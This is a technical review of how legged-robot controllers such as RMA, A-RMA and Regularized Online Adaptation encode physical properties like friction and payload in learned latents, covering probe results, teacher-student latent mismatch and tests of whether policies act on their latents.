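The plain transformer, which has no labels and no narrow latent, lost even less reward than DynaMITE, so the gap between DynaMITE's 2.3% loss and the LSTM's 16.7% is weak evidence that estimating the physics made the controller robust. The policy without history hardly changed from its starting level because it did badly everywhere. The LSTM lost the most partly because it started with the highest reward, although it ended up 0.3 below DynaMITE under severe shift. In the four-way comparison, the labels improved the severe-shift reward by only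 0.03 (p = 0.67).

### Could the zero be a mistake?

Friction might be undecodable because the feet rarely slip, but an R² of zero for all five parameters is surprising. Extra mass should affect the joints at every step, and the training loss rewarded predicting it. The published numbers rule out only some of the possible explanations.

**The controllers may have had too little training.** Chamachot trained each one for 10 million steps, which took about 14 minutes on a laptop and gave each of the 512 simulated robots about six and a half minutes of experience. RMA's first phase used 1.2 billion steps, 120 times as many. The evaluation episodes continued after falls. If Chamachot collected the probe data in the same way, some of it may come from robots lying on the floor, whose motion contains little information about friction or motor strength. However, the labels had some influence on training,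 since they supplied 20–40% of the gradient's length.

**The history may be too short.** DynaMITE uses 160 ms of history, while RMA uses 500 ms. A shorter window is less likely to contain a slip, which could matter a great deal for friction. Window length is a poor explanation for mass, because a quadruped controller described below estimates the force of a load from 180 ms of history.

The total squared error of the five prediction networks fell from 7.2 to 3.7 during training, but Chamachot gives neither the ranges nor the variances of the targets, so the fall doesn't show whether the networks learned to use the latent. If each target was scaled to unit variance, always guessing the means would give a total error of 5, and 3.7 would correspond to an average R² of 0.26, which would contradict the probes. If the targets were in raw units, the networks may have learned only the averages. For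 example, a network whose outputs start near 0 can reduce its error without using the latent by learning to output 1 for a parameter centred on 1. In raw units, a delay measured in seconds would also contribute almost nothing to the loss.

A ridge probe on unscaled latents may also miss anything stored in the latent's smallest directions. The largest and smallest singular values differ by a factor of about 316, so the variances along those directions differ by a factor of about 100,000.

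**Repeated parameter values.** The roughly 36,000 latents come from 200 episodes in each of 32 environments, or 6,400 walks, so each walk supplies five or six rows with the same parameters. Splitting those rows at random between training and test sets would raise the scores, so it can't explain a score of zero, but it might explain the LSTM's ridge scores. With 128 numbers per latent and 6,400 separate draws of the parameters, a linear probe can gain up to about 0.02 by memorising individual walks, and the ridge scores range from 0.006 to 0.026. The network probe's 0.101 for friction is harder to explain this way, because memorisation should help about equally with every parameter and the other four scores are less than half as high.

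A logging fault that matched the recorded parameters to the wrong robots would remove any real signal. Both policies went through the same procedure, so the LSTM's friction score makes a pipeline-wide fault unlikely. An error could still have affected only DynaMITE's latents.

#### The mutual information score

Chamachot also reports that DynaMITE's latent shares 0.233 nats of information with the parameters, compared with 0.028 for the LSTM. By the usual conversion for jointly normal variables (R² = 1 − e^(−2I) for I in nats), 0.233 nats would correspond to an R² of 0.37. This seems to contradict the probes, but 0.233 is the overall figure for all five parameters. It is close to the sum of the five separate figures, 0.215. Converted one by one, these give much lower values:

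| Parameter | Information in DynaMITE's latent (nats) | Matching R² | Network probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.054 | 0.10 | −0.001 |
| Mass | 0.091 | 0.17 | −0.002 |
| Motor strength | 0.037 | 0.07 | −0.002 |
| Contact stiffness | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| Action delay | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.000 |

The largest conflict is now for mass, where the information estimate is 0.17 and the network's score is zero. The 64-unit network may have failed to learn a curved relationship, but the information estimate may also be too high, since repeated rows from the same walk can inflate this kind of nearest-neighbour estimate. The software function that Chamachot used also handles one latent number at a time, so each figure in the table must combine 24 estimates. If Chamachot added them up, information shared by several latent numbers would count several times. The 24 numbers probably overlap a lot,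 because their effective rank is only about 5.

The quickest check would be to run the five prediction networks, which are already trained to decode the same latent, on the probe data and compare their errors with the variance of each parameter. If the networks beat a constant guess while the probes don't, the fault lies in the probes or the logging. If the networks do no better than a constant guess, the latent probably never encoded the parameters, and training for longer is the next thing to try. Chamachot has published the code, and a single training run takes minutes.

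Until someone does this, DynaMITE is good evidence that a block named "friction" and trained on friction labels may not encode friction. It is weak evidence about a latent like RMA's, which comes from far longer training and a longer history. Chamachot draws a similarly limited conclusion and does not rule out decodable latents.

### Forces and ground properties

In most of the successful cases, a network was trained to output the quantity being decoded. This shows that motion contains the information, but not that a policy's own latent would contain it without that training.

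Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a supervised estimator together with a policy for the Unitree Go1. Its encoder takes ten observations spanning 0.18 seconds and outputs the body's velocity, the external force along three axes in newtons, and ten other numbers with no assigned meaning. The policy receives all 16 numbers. During training, the simulator applied forces of up to 70 N in random directions and drew a new force every 11 seconds.

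In simulation, the typical error per axis was between 1.44 and 2.83 N. The force along each axis has a standard deviation of about 23 N in training, so even the larger error would correspond to an R² of about 0.98 over the training forces. The test conditions were favourable, with flat ground, constant friction, no sensor noise and a filter that removed outlying errors. Still, the results differ greatly from DynaMITE's, although both methods add a supervised loss to PPO. Wang and colleagues scale their targets to unit variance and give the estimation loss a weight of 3, compared with DynaMITE's 0.1. They also train for longer, collecting 20 million samples before freezing the scaling statistics, twice as many as in DynaMITE's whole training run.

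On a real Go1 standing still, the estimator put the force from a 5 kg dumbbell, which weighs 49 N, at 45.9 N. For two horizontal pulls, it estimated 39.7 N when a spring scale read 41 N, and 50.1 N when the scale read 45 N. The robot also walked with an 8.5 kg payload, but Wang and colleagues had no reference measurement of the force while it was moving.

These estimates are accurate partly because the simulator varied friction and external forces but kept motor strength fixed, so the network never had to distinguish a heavy load from weak motors. If all the motors of a 12 kg robot lost 10% of their strength, its joints would sag as if it carried an extra 1.3 kg, and the estimator would probably output about 13 N of downward force that isn't there. Wang and colleagues warn that contact, terrain and motor behaviour can confound the estimate.

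#### Friction and stiffness under each foot

Chen and colleagues' stand-alone decoder for ANYmal is also a supervised network, trained on 18 hours of simulated walking. It does not take the policy's latent as input. Its average error for stiffness is 0.46 on a scale from 1 to 10. That is about a fifth of the 2.25 average error from always guessing the midpoint, assuming stiffness is uniformly distributed.

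Their friction results allow an informal comparison of how much information about friction is in the robot's motion and how much is in a policy's latent. The earlier ANYmal decoder in their comparison, from Miki and colleagues, works from the policy's belief state. Its average friction error is 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would give if friction is uniform between 0 and 1. The separate network's error of 0.15 shows that the motion contained more information about friction than the older decoder recovered. Part of the older decoder's error may come from differences between the two training simulations.

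The gap was wider on the real robot. When ANYmal walked backwards onto a wet whiteboard, the separate network estimated low friction for the feet on the board and high friction for those still on the floor. Miki and colleagues' decoder gave the same estimate for all four feet. Chen and colleagues measure error as how far an estimate falls outside the range supported by their replays in simulation. By this measure, the average error for one hind foot on the whiteboard was 0.02 for the separate network and 0.33 for Miki and colleagues' decoder. However, the separate network's friction estimate drifts when the robot stands still, and the network failed to detect the softness of a foam board 5 cm thick.

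#### A latent that responds to kicks

*PA-LOCO* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a Go1 controller whose teacher has three separate encoders, for the ground, the robot's own state and external forces. The force encoder receives the true forces over the last ten time steps and outputs a three-number latent. The student learns to reproduce all three latents from one second of motion, but it never has to output a force in newtons.

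In a test on the real robot, someone kicks it from the front while it walks at 1 m/s. The three force numbers stay near zero before the kick, change as the robot is thrown backwards, and return to zero as it recovers. This is better evidence than RMA's oil plot because the numbers return to zero after the disturbance, and because Xiao and colleagues plot all three, so they couldn't have picked only the ones that moved. But a kick that reverses the robot's direction of travel changes nearly every sensor reading, and one kick can't show whether the latent measures the size of the force.

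Xiao and colleagues study the size and direction of forces in simulation. In a t-SNE plot, the latents for steady backward forces of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 N form separate groups. A correlation heatmap shows opposite signs for forward and backward forces of 20 N. They take this as evidence that the student is aware of the force. However, they describe obtaining these latents by encoding the privileged force, state and terrain information, which means they used the teacher's encoders. An encoder that receives the true force will produce different outputs for 10 and 40 N. Repeating the plot with the student's encoder, and adding a probe that predicts the force in newtons, would test the claim properly.

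### Why a push is easier to decode than a weak motor

A 40 N push accelerates a 12 kg robot at about 3.3 m/s², a third of gravity. The body's motion sensors register this immediately, and the policy has to respond to avoid a fall, so training on reward favours a latent that encodes the push. A slightly weak motor rarely causes a fall, so the policy may only need a gait that tolerates it, as Siekmann and colleagues suggest for joint mass and damping.

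The encoder and the probe also have more examples to learn from when a quantity changes during the walk. If 200 simulated robots walk for five minutes each, and the simulator draws a new force for each robot every 11 seconds, the log contains more than 5,000 different forces. It contains only 200 values of friction or motor strength if these stay fixed for each robot.

Some changing quantities are easy to decode simply because the policy receives them directly. Pan and colleagues' blind policy, for instance, receives the direction of gravity as an input. A probe score for gravity direction therefore measures how well the network preserves a sensor reading and can't be compared with a score for friction, which the network has to infer.

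A policy with a long memory can collect evidence about a fixed quantity over many strides, so a quantity is not harder to estimate just because it is fixed. A changing force may be gone before the estimate catches up. Payload is also fixed, but unlike friction it affects the joints all the time, and Wang and colleagues' estimator recovers it as a downward force.

The main obstacle to decoding motor strength is probably confusion with load. The 13 N of false force from a 10% loss of strength is several times larger than the estimator's typical error, so a weakness shared by all the motors would be easy to detect if nothing else varied. An analyst can test for this confusion by probing motor strength once with the payload held constant and once with it varying. A much lower R² when the payload varies would mean that the latent encodes the combined effect of load and strength, but not each one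 separately.

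## How closely the student's latent matches the teacher's

Probes measure what a student's latent contains, but Kumar and colleagues trained RMA's student for something else, to reproduce its teacher's latent. A close match does not guarantee a high probe score for friction, because the teacher may never have encoded friction. A poor match does not mean that the robot will walk differently either. Each of these comparisons needs its own measure:

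| Comparison | Measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Student latent with teacher latent | R² = 1 − Σ‖ẑ − z‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖², on new robots | Whether either latent contains friction or payload |
| Student latent with physical parameter | R² of a probe, on new robots | Whether the policy uses the parameter |
| Student action with teacher action | Typical difference in joint targets, in radians, when the same policy receives ẑ and then z | Whether small differences add up over a walk |

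In the first row, z̄ is the average teacher latent. Dividing by the spread of the teacher's latents matters because the raw squared error has no fixed scale. Halving every latent value and doubling the weights the policy applies to them leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged but cuts the squared error to a quarter.

The measures can disagree. If a 12 kg robot carries 6 kg with motors at strength 1.0, and the student's output corresponds to 5.1 kg and a strength of 0.95, the payload estimate is off by 0.9 kg. But the ratio of total mass (robot plus payload) to motor strength is the same, so the joints need the same correction.

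The action measure covers only one moment at a time. *SOLO* (2026), which presents a humanoid controller, criticises the usual practice of matching the teacher's current action because it ignores the later states that the student's own actions lead to. It therefore includes the difference from the teacher at the next state in the policy's reward. The simplest precaution for an analyst is to run whole walks with each latent and compare how long the robot stays upright.

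### From latent error to action error

Let δ = ẑ − z be the student's latent error. To first order, the resulting error in the action is

π(x, ẑ) − π(x, z) ≈ Jδ, with J = ∂π/∂z

The Jacobian J contains the change in each joint target per unit change in each latent number. In RMA it has 12 rows and 8 columns.

For example, if a policy with two latent numbers sets one knee's target to 0.5z₁ + 0.01z₂ plus terms that don't involve the latent, then J = (0.5, 0.01). A student with a latent error of (0.1, 0) moves the knee target by 0.05 radians. An error of (0, 1) is ten times as large but moves the target by only 0.01 radians. With the position gain of 55 that Kumar and colleagues use on the real A1, these errors change the knee torque by about 2.75 and 0.55 N·m. An error of (0.02, −1) has no effect because its two parts cancel.

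The squared action error is therefore about δᵀJᵀJδ, while the latent loss is δᵀδ, which weights every direction equally. With 64 latent numbers and 12 joint targets, at least 52 independent directions in the latent have no first-order effect on the action at any given moment. These directions change during a stride because J depends on the robot's state, so an error that is harmless while a leg bears weight may matter when the leg swings. The approximation fails for large errors, but running the policy once with each latent gives the exact difference in action and takes very little compute.

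Developers can also make the latent error more informative about the action error. In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a quadruped policy to keep variations in its latent aligned with variations in its actions. If equal latent errors caused equal action errors, the ordinary latent loss would also be a fair measure of action error.

### Comparing separately trained controllers

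Within one RMA training run, the student learns its own teacher's coordinates, so the two latents are directly comparable. This doesn't hold across separate runs, because the reward doesn't determine what each number in the latent represents. For any invertible matrix A, a policy that receives Az and multiplies it by A⁻¹ in its first layer behaves exactly like one that receives the latent z.

Suppose one teacher outputs (friction, payload) and another outputs (payload, −friction), with both quantities independent and scaled to zero mean and unit variance. The latents contain the same information, but the R² between them is −1. Swapping the axes and changing one sign raises the R² to 1.

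To align two latents, the analyst has to record both for the same conditions, subtract the means, fit a linear map from one to the other, and score it on conditions left out of the fit. Fitting a second map in the opposite direction shows whether one latent contains something that the other lacks. A stricter test allows only rotations and reflections. If the rows of Z₁ and Z₂ are matching latents of equal width, the best such map is

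Q = UVᵀ, where Z₁ᵀZ₂ = UΣVᵀ

is the singular value decomposition. This test gives a low score if the two latents differ in how strongly they scale friction and payload, even when a general linear map would match them perfectly.

The latents of two teachers like RMA's are easy to align because their encoders take only the 17 environment values. An analyst can randomly generate thousands of sets of these values and pass them through both encoders without running a simulation. Student encoders need real histories as input, so two hundred robots give only two hundred combinations of the fixed parameters, which a 64-by-64 map can easily overfit.

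### RMA's benchmark

Kumar and colleagues compared six policies in simulation, using the wider test ranges and drawing new conditions about once a second. The results are averages over three training runs with 1,000 episodes each:

| Policy | Success (%) | Reward | Distance (m) | Time to fall (share of episode) | Samples for adaptation | Ground impact | Torque | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
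| Robust: trained without a latent | 62.4 | 4.62 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0 | 4.20 | 527.59 | 122.50 |
| System identification: estimates the raw parameters | 56.5 | 4.82 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 0 | 4.03 | 565.85 | 149.75 |
| AWR: optimises the latent on test data | 41.7 | 4.17 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 40,000 | 4.02 | 599.71 | 162.60 |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1 | 4.72 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0 | 4.55 | 524.18 | 106.25 |
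| RMA | 73.5 | 5.22 | 1.34 | 0.85 | 0 | 4.27 | 500.00 | 92.85 |
| Expert: receives the true latent | 76.2 | 5.23 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 0 | 3.90 | 485.07 | 85.56 |

Lower is better in the last three columns. "Smoothness" measures how much the torques change between steps, so a high value means jerky movement.

Using the student's latent recovers 89% of the difference in success between the policy without adaptation and the expert. The policy with this latent almost equals the expert in reward and distance, although its torques change about 9% more between steps and its foot impacts are about 9% harder. The policy without adaptation does worse than the robust policy, which never had a latent. This suggests that removing the latent from a policy that has learned to rely on it can reduce performance more than training without one.

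The table contains no latent error, probe score or action error. The gap in success could be this small even if ẑ were far from z, as long as they differed only in directions that the policy ignores. Part of the remaining 2.7 points is probably due to delay rather than a permanent mismatch, because the expert receives the new latent as soon as conditions change, while the student's half-second history still contains the old conditions.

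The system identification result is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues conclude that estimating the parameters explicitly is difficult and unnecessary. They may be right, but the scaling of the loss could also matter. If the network learned the parameters in raw units, a payload with a 6 kg range would have about 900 times the variance of a motor strength with a 0.2 range, so errors in motor strength would contribute little to a squared-error loss. A latent partly avoids this problem because training the teacher for reward influences how strongly each quantity affects the latent. Estimation errors for each parameter would have shown whether motor strength was estimated especially poorly.

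### Adapting the policy to an imperfect latent

The mismatch can do much more harm on a two-legged robot. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) applied RMA to Cassie in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, compressing 147 privileged values into eight latent numbers. The student's latent error stayed too high even with about two seconds of history. They attribute this to quantities that the motion doesn't fully reveal.

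Their method, A-RMA, adds a third training phase. It freezes the history encoder φ and continues to train the policy by reinforcement learning, now with the student's latent as its input:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], with aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, gₜ, ẑₜ)

Here gₜ is the command, rₜ the reward and γ the discount applied to later rewards. The phase has no latent loss. These are the results in simulation, where episodes last at most 20 seconds:

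| Policy | Return | Jerk | Mean time to fall (s) | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 273.6 | 0.92 | 11.4 | 0.29 |
| A-RMA | 335.8 | 0.30 | 14.0 | 0.30 |
| With privileged information | 340.0 | 0.28 | 14.2 | 0.27 |

A-RMA recovers over 90% of the lost return and removes two thirds of the jerk with the same encoder as before. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to tolerate latent error. An ideal student outputs an average over the conditions that fit its history. Training a policy only on exact latents doesn't teach it to act cautiously when it receives such an average, but fine-tuning can.

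The size of the gain is uncertain, because each result comes from only ten episodes and A-RMA had 2,000 extra iterations of policy training. Giving the original policy the same extra training with the true latent would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training alone. In a second, more detailed simulator, A-RMA tracked speed only slightly better, with errors of 0.085 against 0.091 m/s forwards and 0.095 against 0.097 m/s sideways. Both policies could walk on surfaces with friction as low as 0.2.

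A probe fitted to the teacher's latent still applies after this phase because the encoder hasn't changed. But the policy's Jacobian has changed, so action errors calculated earlier are out of date.

### Making the teacher predictable

A-RMA accepts the student's error and changes the policy. Fu, Cheng and Pathak (2022), in *Deep Whole-Body Control*, try to prevent the error by changing the teacher. They call the distance between the two latents the *realizability gap*, because some of the teacher's latent may be impossible to predict from the student's sensors. Their method, Regularized Online Adaptation, trains everything together with the loss

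L = −J_RL + λ‖z − sg[ẑ]‖ + ‖sg[z] − ẑ‖

J_RL is the expected reward and is unrelated to the Jacobian. The operator sg ("stop gradient") treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The last term moves the student's latent towards the teacher's, and the middle term moves the teacher's towards the student's. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. If λ stays at 0 and the student trains only after the teacher has finished, the method becomes RMA. The loss that Dai and colleagues use lacks the middle term.

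Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Go1 quadruped with a robot arm and a 20-number latent:

| | RMA | Regularized Online Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability gap | 0.31 | 0.0002 |
| Survival (%) | 95.2 | 97.4 |
| Walking speed error | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Arm position and orientation error | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The middle term makes the teacher predictable and lowers its survival rate only slightly, from 98.3% to 97.8%. The student's survival rate is 97.4%, almost as high as its teacher's.

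The gap falls by a factor of about 1,500, far more than any of the performance measures improve. A change of scale could explain part of that fall. If the teacher shrank its whole latent to a thousandth of its size and the policy multiplied its input weights by a thousand, the gap would fall from 0.31 to 0.0003, but information and behaviour would stay the same. The middle term rewards such shrinking. The better survival and tracking suggest that scale doesn't explain the whole fall, but the R² between the latents would measure how well they match much better than the distance does.

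As in RAIWAY, the teacher can also reduce the gap by leaving out information. An analyst could check what is left out by probing for friction, payload and motor strength in the latents of teachers trained with and without the middle term. If the term lowered the friction score with little loss of reward, that would mean the teacher trained without it had encoded more about friction than it needed.

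### Adapting on the student's own walks

Two systems from 2026 combine latent matching with later fine-tuning. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to pull a two-wheeled cart. The student copies the teacher's action network and freezes it. Only the history encoder learns, from walks that the student itself generates, with a loss on both actions and latents:

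L = ‖ā − āᵀ‖² + ‖z − zᵀ‖²

In this formula, the superscript T marks the teacher's quantities, and ā is the action without exploration noise. Both actions come from the same frozen network, so the first term is approximately δᵀJᵀJδ. The loss therefore penalises all latent errors, but most heavily those that change how the joints move.

Afterwards, Yang, Lin and colleagues unfreeze the action network and train it together with the encoder on reward alone. This training doesn't constrain the latent to stay in the teacher's coordinates, so a probe fitted to the teacher may no longer work on the student. The analyst should fit a new probe to the student or align the two latents before reusing the old one.

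The final student has a forward speed error of 0.291 m/s, compared with 0.278 for the teacher and 0.292 for a policy trained from history without a teacher. It also uses less motor effort, with a cost of transport of 4.94, compared with 5.25 for the teacher and 5.17 for the policy trained without one. The student is therefore not just a slightly worse copy of the teacher. Training with a teacher made almost no difference to average speed tracking, but its benefit was clearer in a separate test with different cart masses. The results don't include the student before fine-tuning, so they can't show what fine-tuning contributed.

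Fine-tuning has a risk of its own, since a policy can become robust to a bad estimate by ignoring it. Mehta, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Through the Load*, try to prevent this in a Go2 quadruped that carries a loose load and yields when someone pushes the load. They first train a history encoder to match the privileged latent, at the end with the student's latent driving the robot. They then train an estimator of the pushing force, freeze both networks and fine-tune the policy with

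L = L_PPO + λ · E[w·KL(π* ‖ π)] / E[w]

Here π* is a frozen copy of the policy from before fine-tuning. The KL term penalises departures from its actions, and the weight w depends on whether someone is pushing.

With the estimated force, the robot yields by 83% of the commanded distance on average and has a failure rate of 19.8%. With the true force, the figures are 87% and 19.1%. Both versions use the student's latent, so this comparison measures the effect of errors in the force estimate and provides little information about latent mismatch. Mehta and colleagues also don't report the policy's performance without fine-tuning.

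### Explicit estimates or latents?

A controller can avoid matching latents by estimating physical quantities directly. A mass estimate of 4 kg, for example, can be checked with a scale and needs no alignment or probe. RMA's benchmark is evidence against this approach, but later comparisons are more favourable.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) compares explicit and latent estimators for the Go2, trained with the same network design, squared-error loss and 0.4 seconds of history. The explicit estimator predicts each joint's range, torque limit and nominal position, while the latent estimator predicts the policy's internal encoding of those values. In simulation, both came close to the performance of a policy given the true values, across a range of joint limits and payloads.

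Both versions, though, output the trunk's mass as an explicit number, so for payload this doesn't compare explicit estimates with latents. Only the joint properties are explicit in one version and latent in the other. Li, Ai and colleagues chose the explicit version for the real robot because they could inspect its estimates. With a 5 kg payload, the explicit version succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, while a policy that assumed the standard body failed in all 10. They did not test the latent version on hardware.

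The choice of quantity can matter more than its form. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding Key Estimation in Learning Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, trained policies for the Wukong-IV humanoid with different estimator outputs. The success rates come from 20 trials on each type of ground:

| Estimator output | Speed error on the real robot (m/s) | Success on stairs | Success on metal bars |
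|---|---|---|---|
| Body velocity | 0.24 | 75% | 70% |
| Body velocity and a 16-number latent | 0.27 | 75% | 100% |
| Body height and a 16-number latent | 0.39 | 10% | 50% |
| 16-number latent only | 0.39 | 25% | 50% |

An explicit estimate of velocity helps a great deal, while one of body height doesn't. The latent also helps, at least on the metal bars. But this latent learns to reconstruct sensor readings, so its poor results when used alone aren't evidence against latents trained to match a teacher's, as in RMA. None of the policies estimates friction or payload explicitly.

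*SLR* goes furthest in the other direction and uses no privileged target at all. Chen, Wan and colleagues train its encoder partly through the critic, whose reward predictions improve when the latent is informative. The other part of the training uses a small network that predicts the next latent, z̃ₜ₊₁, from the current latent and action:

L = max(‖zₜ₊₁ − z̃ₜ₊₁‖² − ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊ₙ‖² + 1, 0)

The first distance makes the latent predictable. The second pushes it away from a latent recorded at another moment, because a constant latent would be perfectly predictable but useless.

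Whether this loss encourages the latent to encode friction depends on where the other moment comes from. Two moments from one robot's walk usually share friction, so encoding it can't separate their latents, though encoding gait phase can. If the moments come from different robots, encoding friction helps too. The formula takes the other moment from another time step in a sequence, but the published pseudocode draws it at random from stored data, so a probe would be the best way to find out whether the latent encodes friction.

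In training, *SLR* earned more reward than policies with explicit or encoded privileged information. Chen, Wan and colleagues suggest that privileged information represents varied terrain poorly. A simpler explanation is that the policies had different information. The encoded version had ten privileged values, and friction, restitution (bounciness), and one height and one contact value per foot would fill all ten, leaving none for body velocity. *SLR* can infer velocity from its history, and Wang, Wei and colleagues found velocity to be the most useful estimate.

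Chen, Wan and colleagues also inserted *SLR* into other groups' code. On flat ground, it lowered the squared error in forward speed from 0.150 to 0.136 in the code for Regularized Online Adaptation. In the code of a strong recent controller, the two methods had nearly equal errors of 0.013 and 0.014. These results show that a policy can track speed well without a privileged target, but flat ground is an easy test of how well it handles friction or payload.

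In *PrivilegedDreamer*, Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) argue for explicit estimates based on results from five simulated control tasks, none of which involves a quadruped. Their method scores 669 on average, and their version of RMA scores 369. But that version estimates the raw parameter, like the system identification baseline in RMA's own benchmark, so both methods use explicit estimates. They also trained their version of RMA for only 2 million steps, which they suspect was too few.

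A fair test for friction, payload and motor strength would train two estimators with the same history, network and data. One would output the scaled parameters, and the other would output the teacher's encoding of them. The test would then fine-tune each policy by the same amount on its own estimator's output, because A-RMA's results suggest that fine-tuning can matter as much as the quality of the estimate.

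## Whether the controller acts on what the latent contains

A probe can decode friction from a latent even if the legs would move in exactly the same way without that information. This is possible even in the layer just before the action. Pan and colleagues could decode terrain from the 128 numbers in that layer of their humanoid's controller. But the action has only 13 joint targets, so most directions in the layer probably have no effect on it, and the terrain information could lie in those directions. Pan and colleagues fairly describe their result as persistence of information, but they do not test whether the gait depends on that information.

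A policy may also not need the information. For example, a heavy payload makes the knees sag, and a policy that receives the knee angles can raise its joint targets without estimating the payload. A single gait may also work well enough in every condition the robot encounters.

To test whether the controller acts on what the latent contains, the analyst has to change the latent while the robot walks. This is easiest in simulation, where two runs can share the same starting state, command, terrain and random seeds, and differ only in the latent that enters the policy. As with latent mismatch, the most direct measure is the change in action, Δa, when the same policy receives the altered latent instead of the original. Comparing the full runs then shows whether the change affects foot slip, speed tracking or falls.

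Relying on only one of these outcomes is risky. When Kumar and colleagues switched off RMA's adaptation module on the real A1, the robot rarely fell with payloads above 8 kg but failed to move forward. Counting only falls would have made the module seem nearly useless.

### Freeze the latent at its average

The simplest test replaces the latent with its average over all logged walks. The policy still receives its usual sensor readings but loses whatever the latent contained about the current conditions. The average latent should work well enough in typical conditions and harm walking mainly on slippery floors and under heavy loads, so these cases need separate scores.

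In a similar test in RMA's benchmark, success fell from 73.5% to 52.1% without adaptation. On hardware, the robot could still walk on a wooden floor without it. These results are good evidence that the policy uses its latent in difficult conditions, but not that it uses friction information in particular. The paper's main text also doesn't give the latent's value when the adaptation module is off, and a value that never occurred in training could itself cause failures.

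The average latent may also be unlike anything the policy has received. If the latents for different friction values lie along an arc, for example, their average lies off the arc. The logged latent closest to the average is a safer choice.

Freezing a recurrent controller's memory at its average puts it in a state that doesn't occur during normal walking, because the memory cycles with each stride and the average lies in the middle of the cycle. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (2024) describes this test on a simulated ANYmal with 256 memory values. With all of them frozen at their averages over the gait cycle, the robot still walked, but at 1.6 m/s instead of the commanded 2 m/s. The loss of speed can't be attributed to missing information about the ground, because freezing also removed the memory's gait rhythm.

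Freezing the latent in two ways can separate the effect of fixed quantities, such as payload, from the effect of the gait rhythm. Freezing it at each robot's own average removes the rhythm but keeps the fixed quantities, while freezing it at the average over all robots removes both. The difference between the two results is the effect of the fixed quantities.

Calm walking can also fail to reveal that a controller depends on memory. In the same ANYmal study, the robot recovered from a sideways push of 3.5 times its body weight in 100% of trials, but in only 3% when the researchers froze seven memory values. They chose those seven because freezing them had often coincided with failed recoveries in earlier trials. The intact controller recovered from 98% of strong pushes at the start of the gait cycle but only 5% of those 200 ms later, so a fair comparison needs the push to come at the same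 point in the stride.

### Swap in a latent from another condition

In a swap, the analyst records latents that occur on one floor and feeds them to a robot on another, matching the command, terrain and gait phase. If the policy uses the friction information in the latents, those from an oily floor should make the robot walk more cautiously on dry concrete, and those from concrete should make it slip more on oil. A change in the predicted direction is stronger evidence than a general loss of performance, which almost any disturbance could cause.

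*Bilinear gating of motor primitives* (2026) reports a test of this kind for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose policy receives a friction label instead of inferring a latent. On each floor, the policy performed best with the matching label. Comparing labels on the same floor matters because some floors are harder whatever the label.

One latent may also be better on every floor, perhaps because it produces a steadier gait. With S(latent, floor) for the success rate, the benefit of matching alone is

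B = ½ [S(oil, oil) + S(dry, dry) − S(dry, oil) − S(oil, dry)]

Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of runs on oil with the matching latent and 60% with the swapped one, and in 95% and 90% of runs, respectively, on dry ground. B is then 12.5 percentage points. If one latent raised the success rate over the other by the same amount on both floors, B would be zero.

Latents recorded from two different robots usually differ in payload and motor strength as well as friction. RMA lets an analyst vary friction alone, because its teacher computes the latent directly from the 17 environment values. The analyst can change the friction value, recompute the latent and feed it to the base policy, which the teacher and student share, without using a probe. Large changes can still give misleading results. For example, a latent for a 6 kg payload is inconsistent with joints that barely sag, and the policy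 may have had little training on such combinations.

*PAKE* (He, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests this by swapping latents between runs of a simulated quadruped with a robot arm. The latent selects among arm and torso postures that reach the same target, so it doesn't estimate a physical property, but the same test would work for friction. Each of 200 targets was run under six conditions, five of them with a 25 N force on the torso. Latents were swapped at every step, but only between runs with the same target, so differences between targets can't explain the result. With its own latents, the robot's final position error was 4.9% lower than with swapped ones, and its orientation error was 10.2% lower.

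He and colleagues also replaced the latent in other ways, on a larger set of targets:

| Replacement | Position error with the robot's own latent | Orientation error with the robot's own latent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.0% lower | 3.3% lower |
| Latents shuffled between targets | 3.1% lower | 4.8% lower |
| Random latents | 1.2% lower | 0.9% higher |

These effects are small even though the latent is designed to help set the arm's posture. This is probably because nearly every latent leads to a posture that reaches the target, so the joints can move quite differently without much change in tracking error. A small change in that error is therefore weak evidence that a policy ignores its latent. Measuring the action change Δa would show whether the latent affects the policy's actions.

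### Move the latent along a probe's direction

A ridge probe estimates friction as ŷ = w·z + b. To raise its estimate by an amount Δ, the analyst can use

z′ = z + Δ·w / ‖w‖²

and check whether slip, step length or joint targets change steadily as Δ grows. But the probe's weights point in the direction that best *predicts* friction, which may not be the direction in which the latent moves when friction changes.

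For example, suppose a latent has two numbers, friction + s and s, where s varies with the stride. The weights (1, −1) decode friction perfectly because s cancels. But moving the latent in the direction (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which a real change in friction would not do. The policy might then react to a false gait phase, and the analyst would mistake this for a reaction to friction.

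A better direction is the average change in the latent per unit of friction:

d = Cov(z, y) / Var(y)

Here y is friction, and if it is independent of s, d is (1, 0), as it should be. The logging runs have to vary friction independently of payload and terrain, or d will include their effects. The altered latents should also stay within the range seen in normal walking. Moves of similar size in random directions serve as a control, because a sensitive policy may react to any change.

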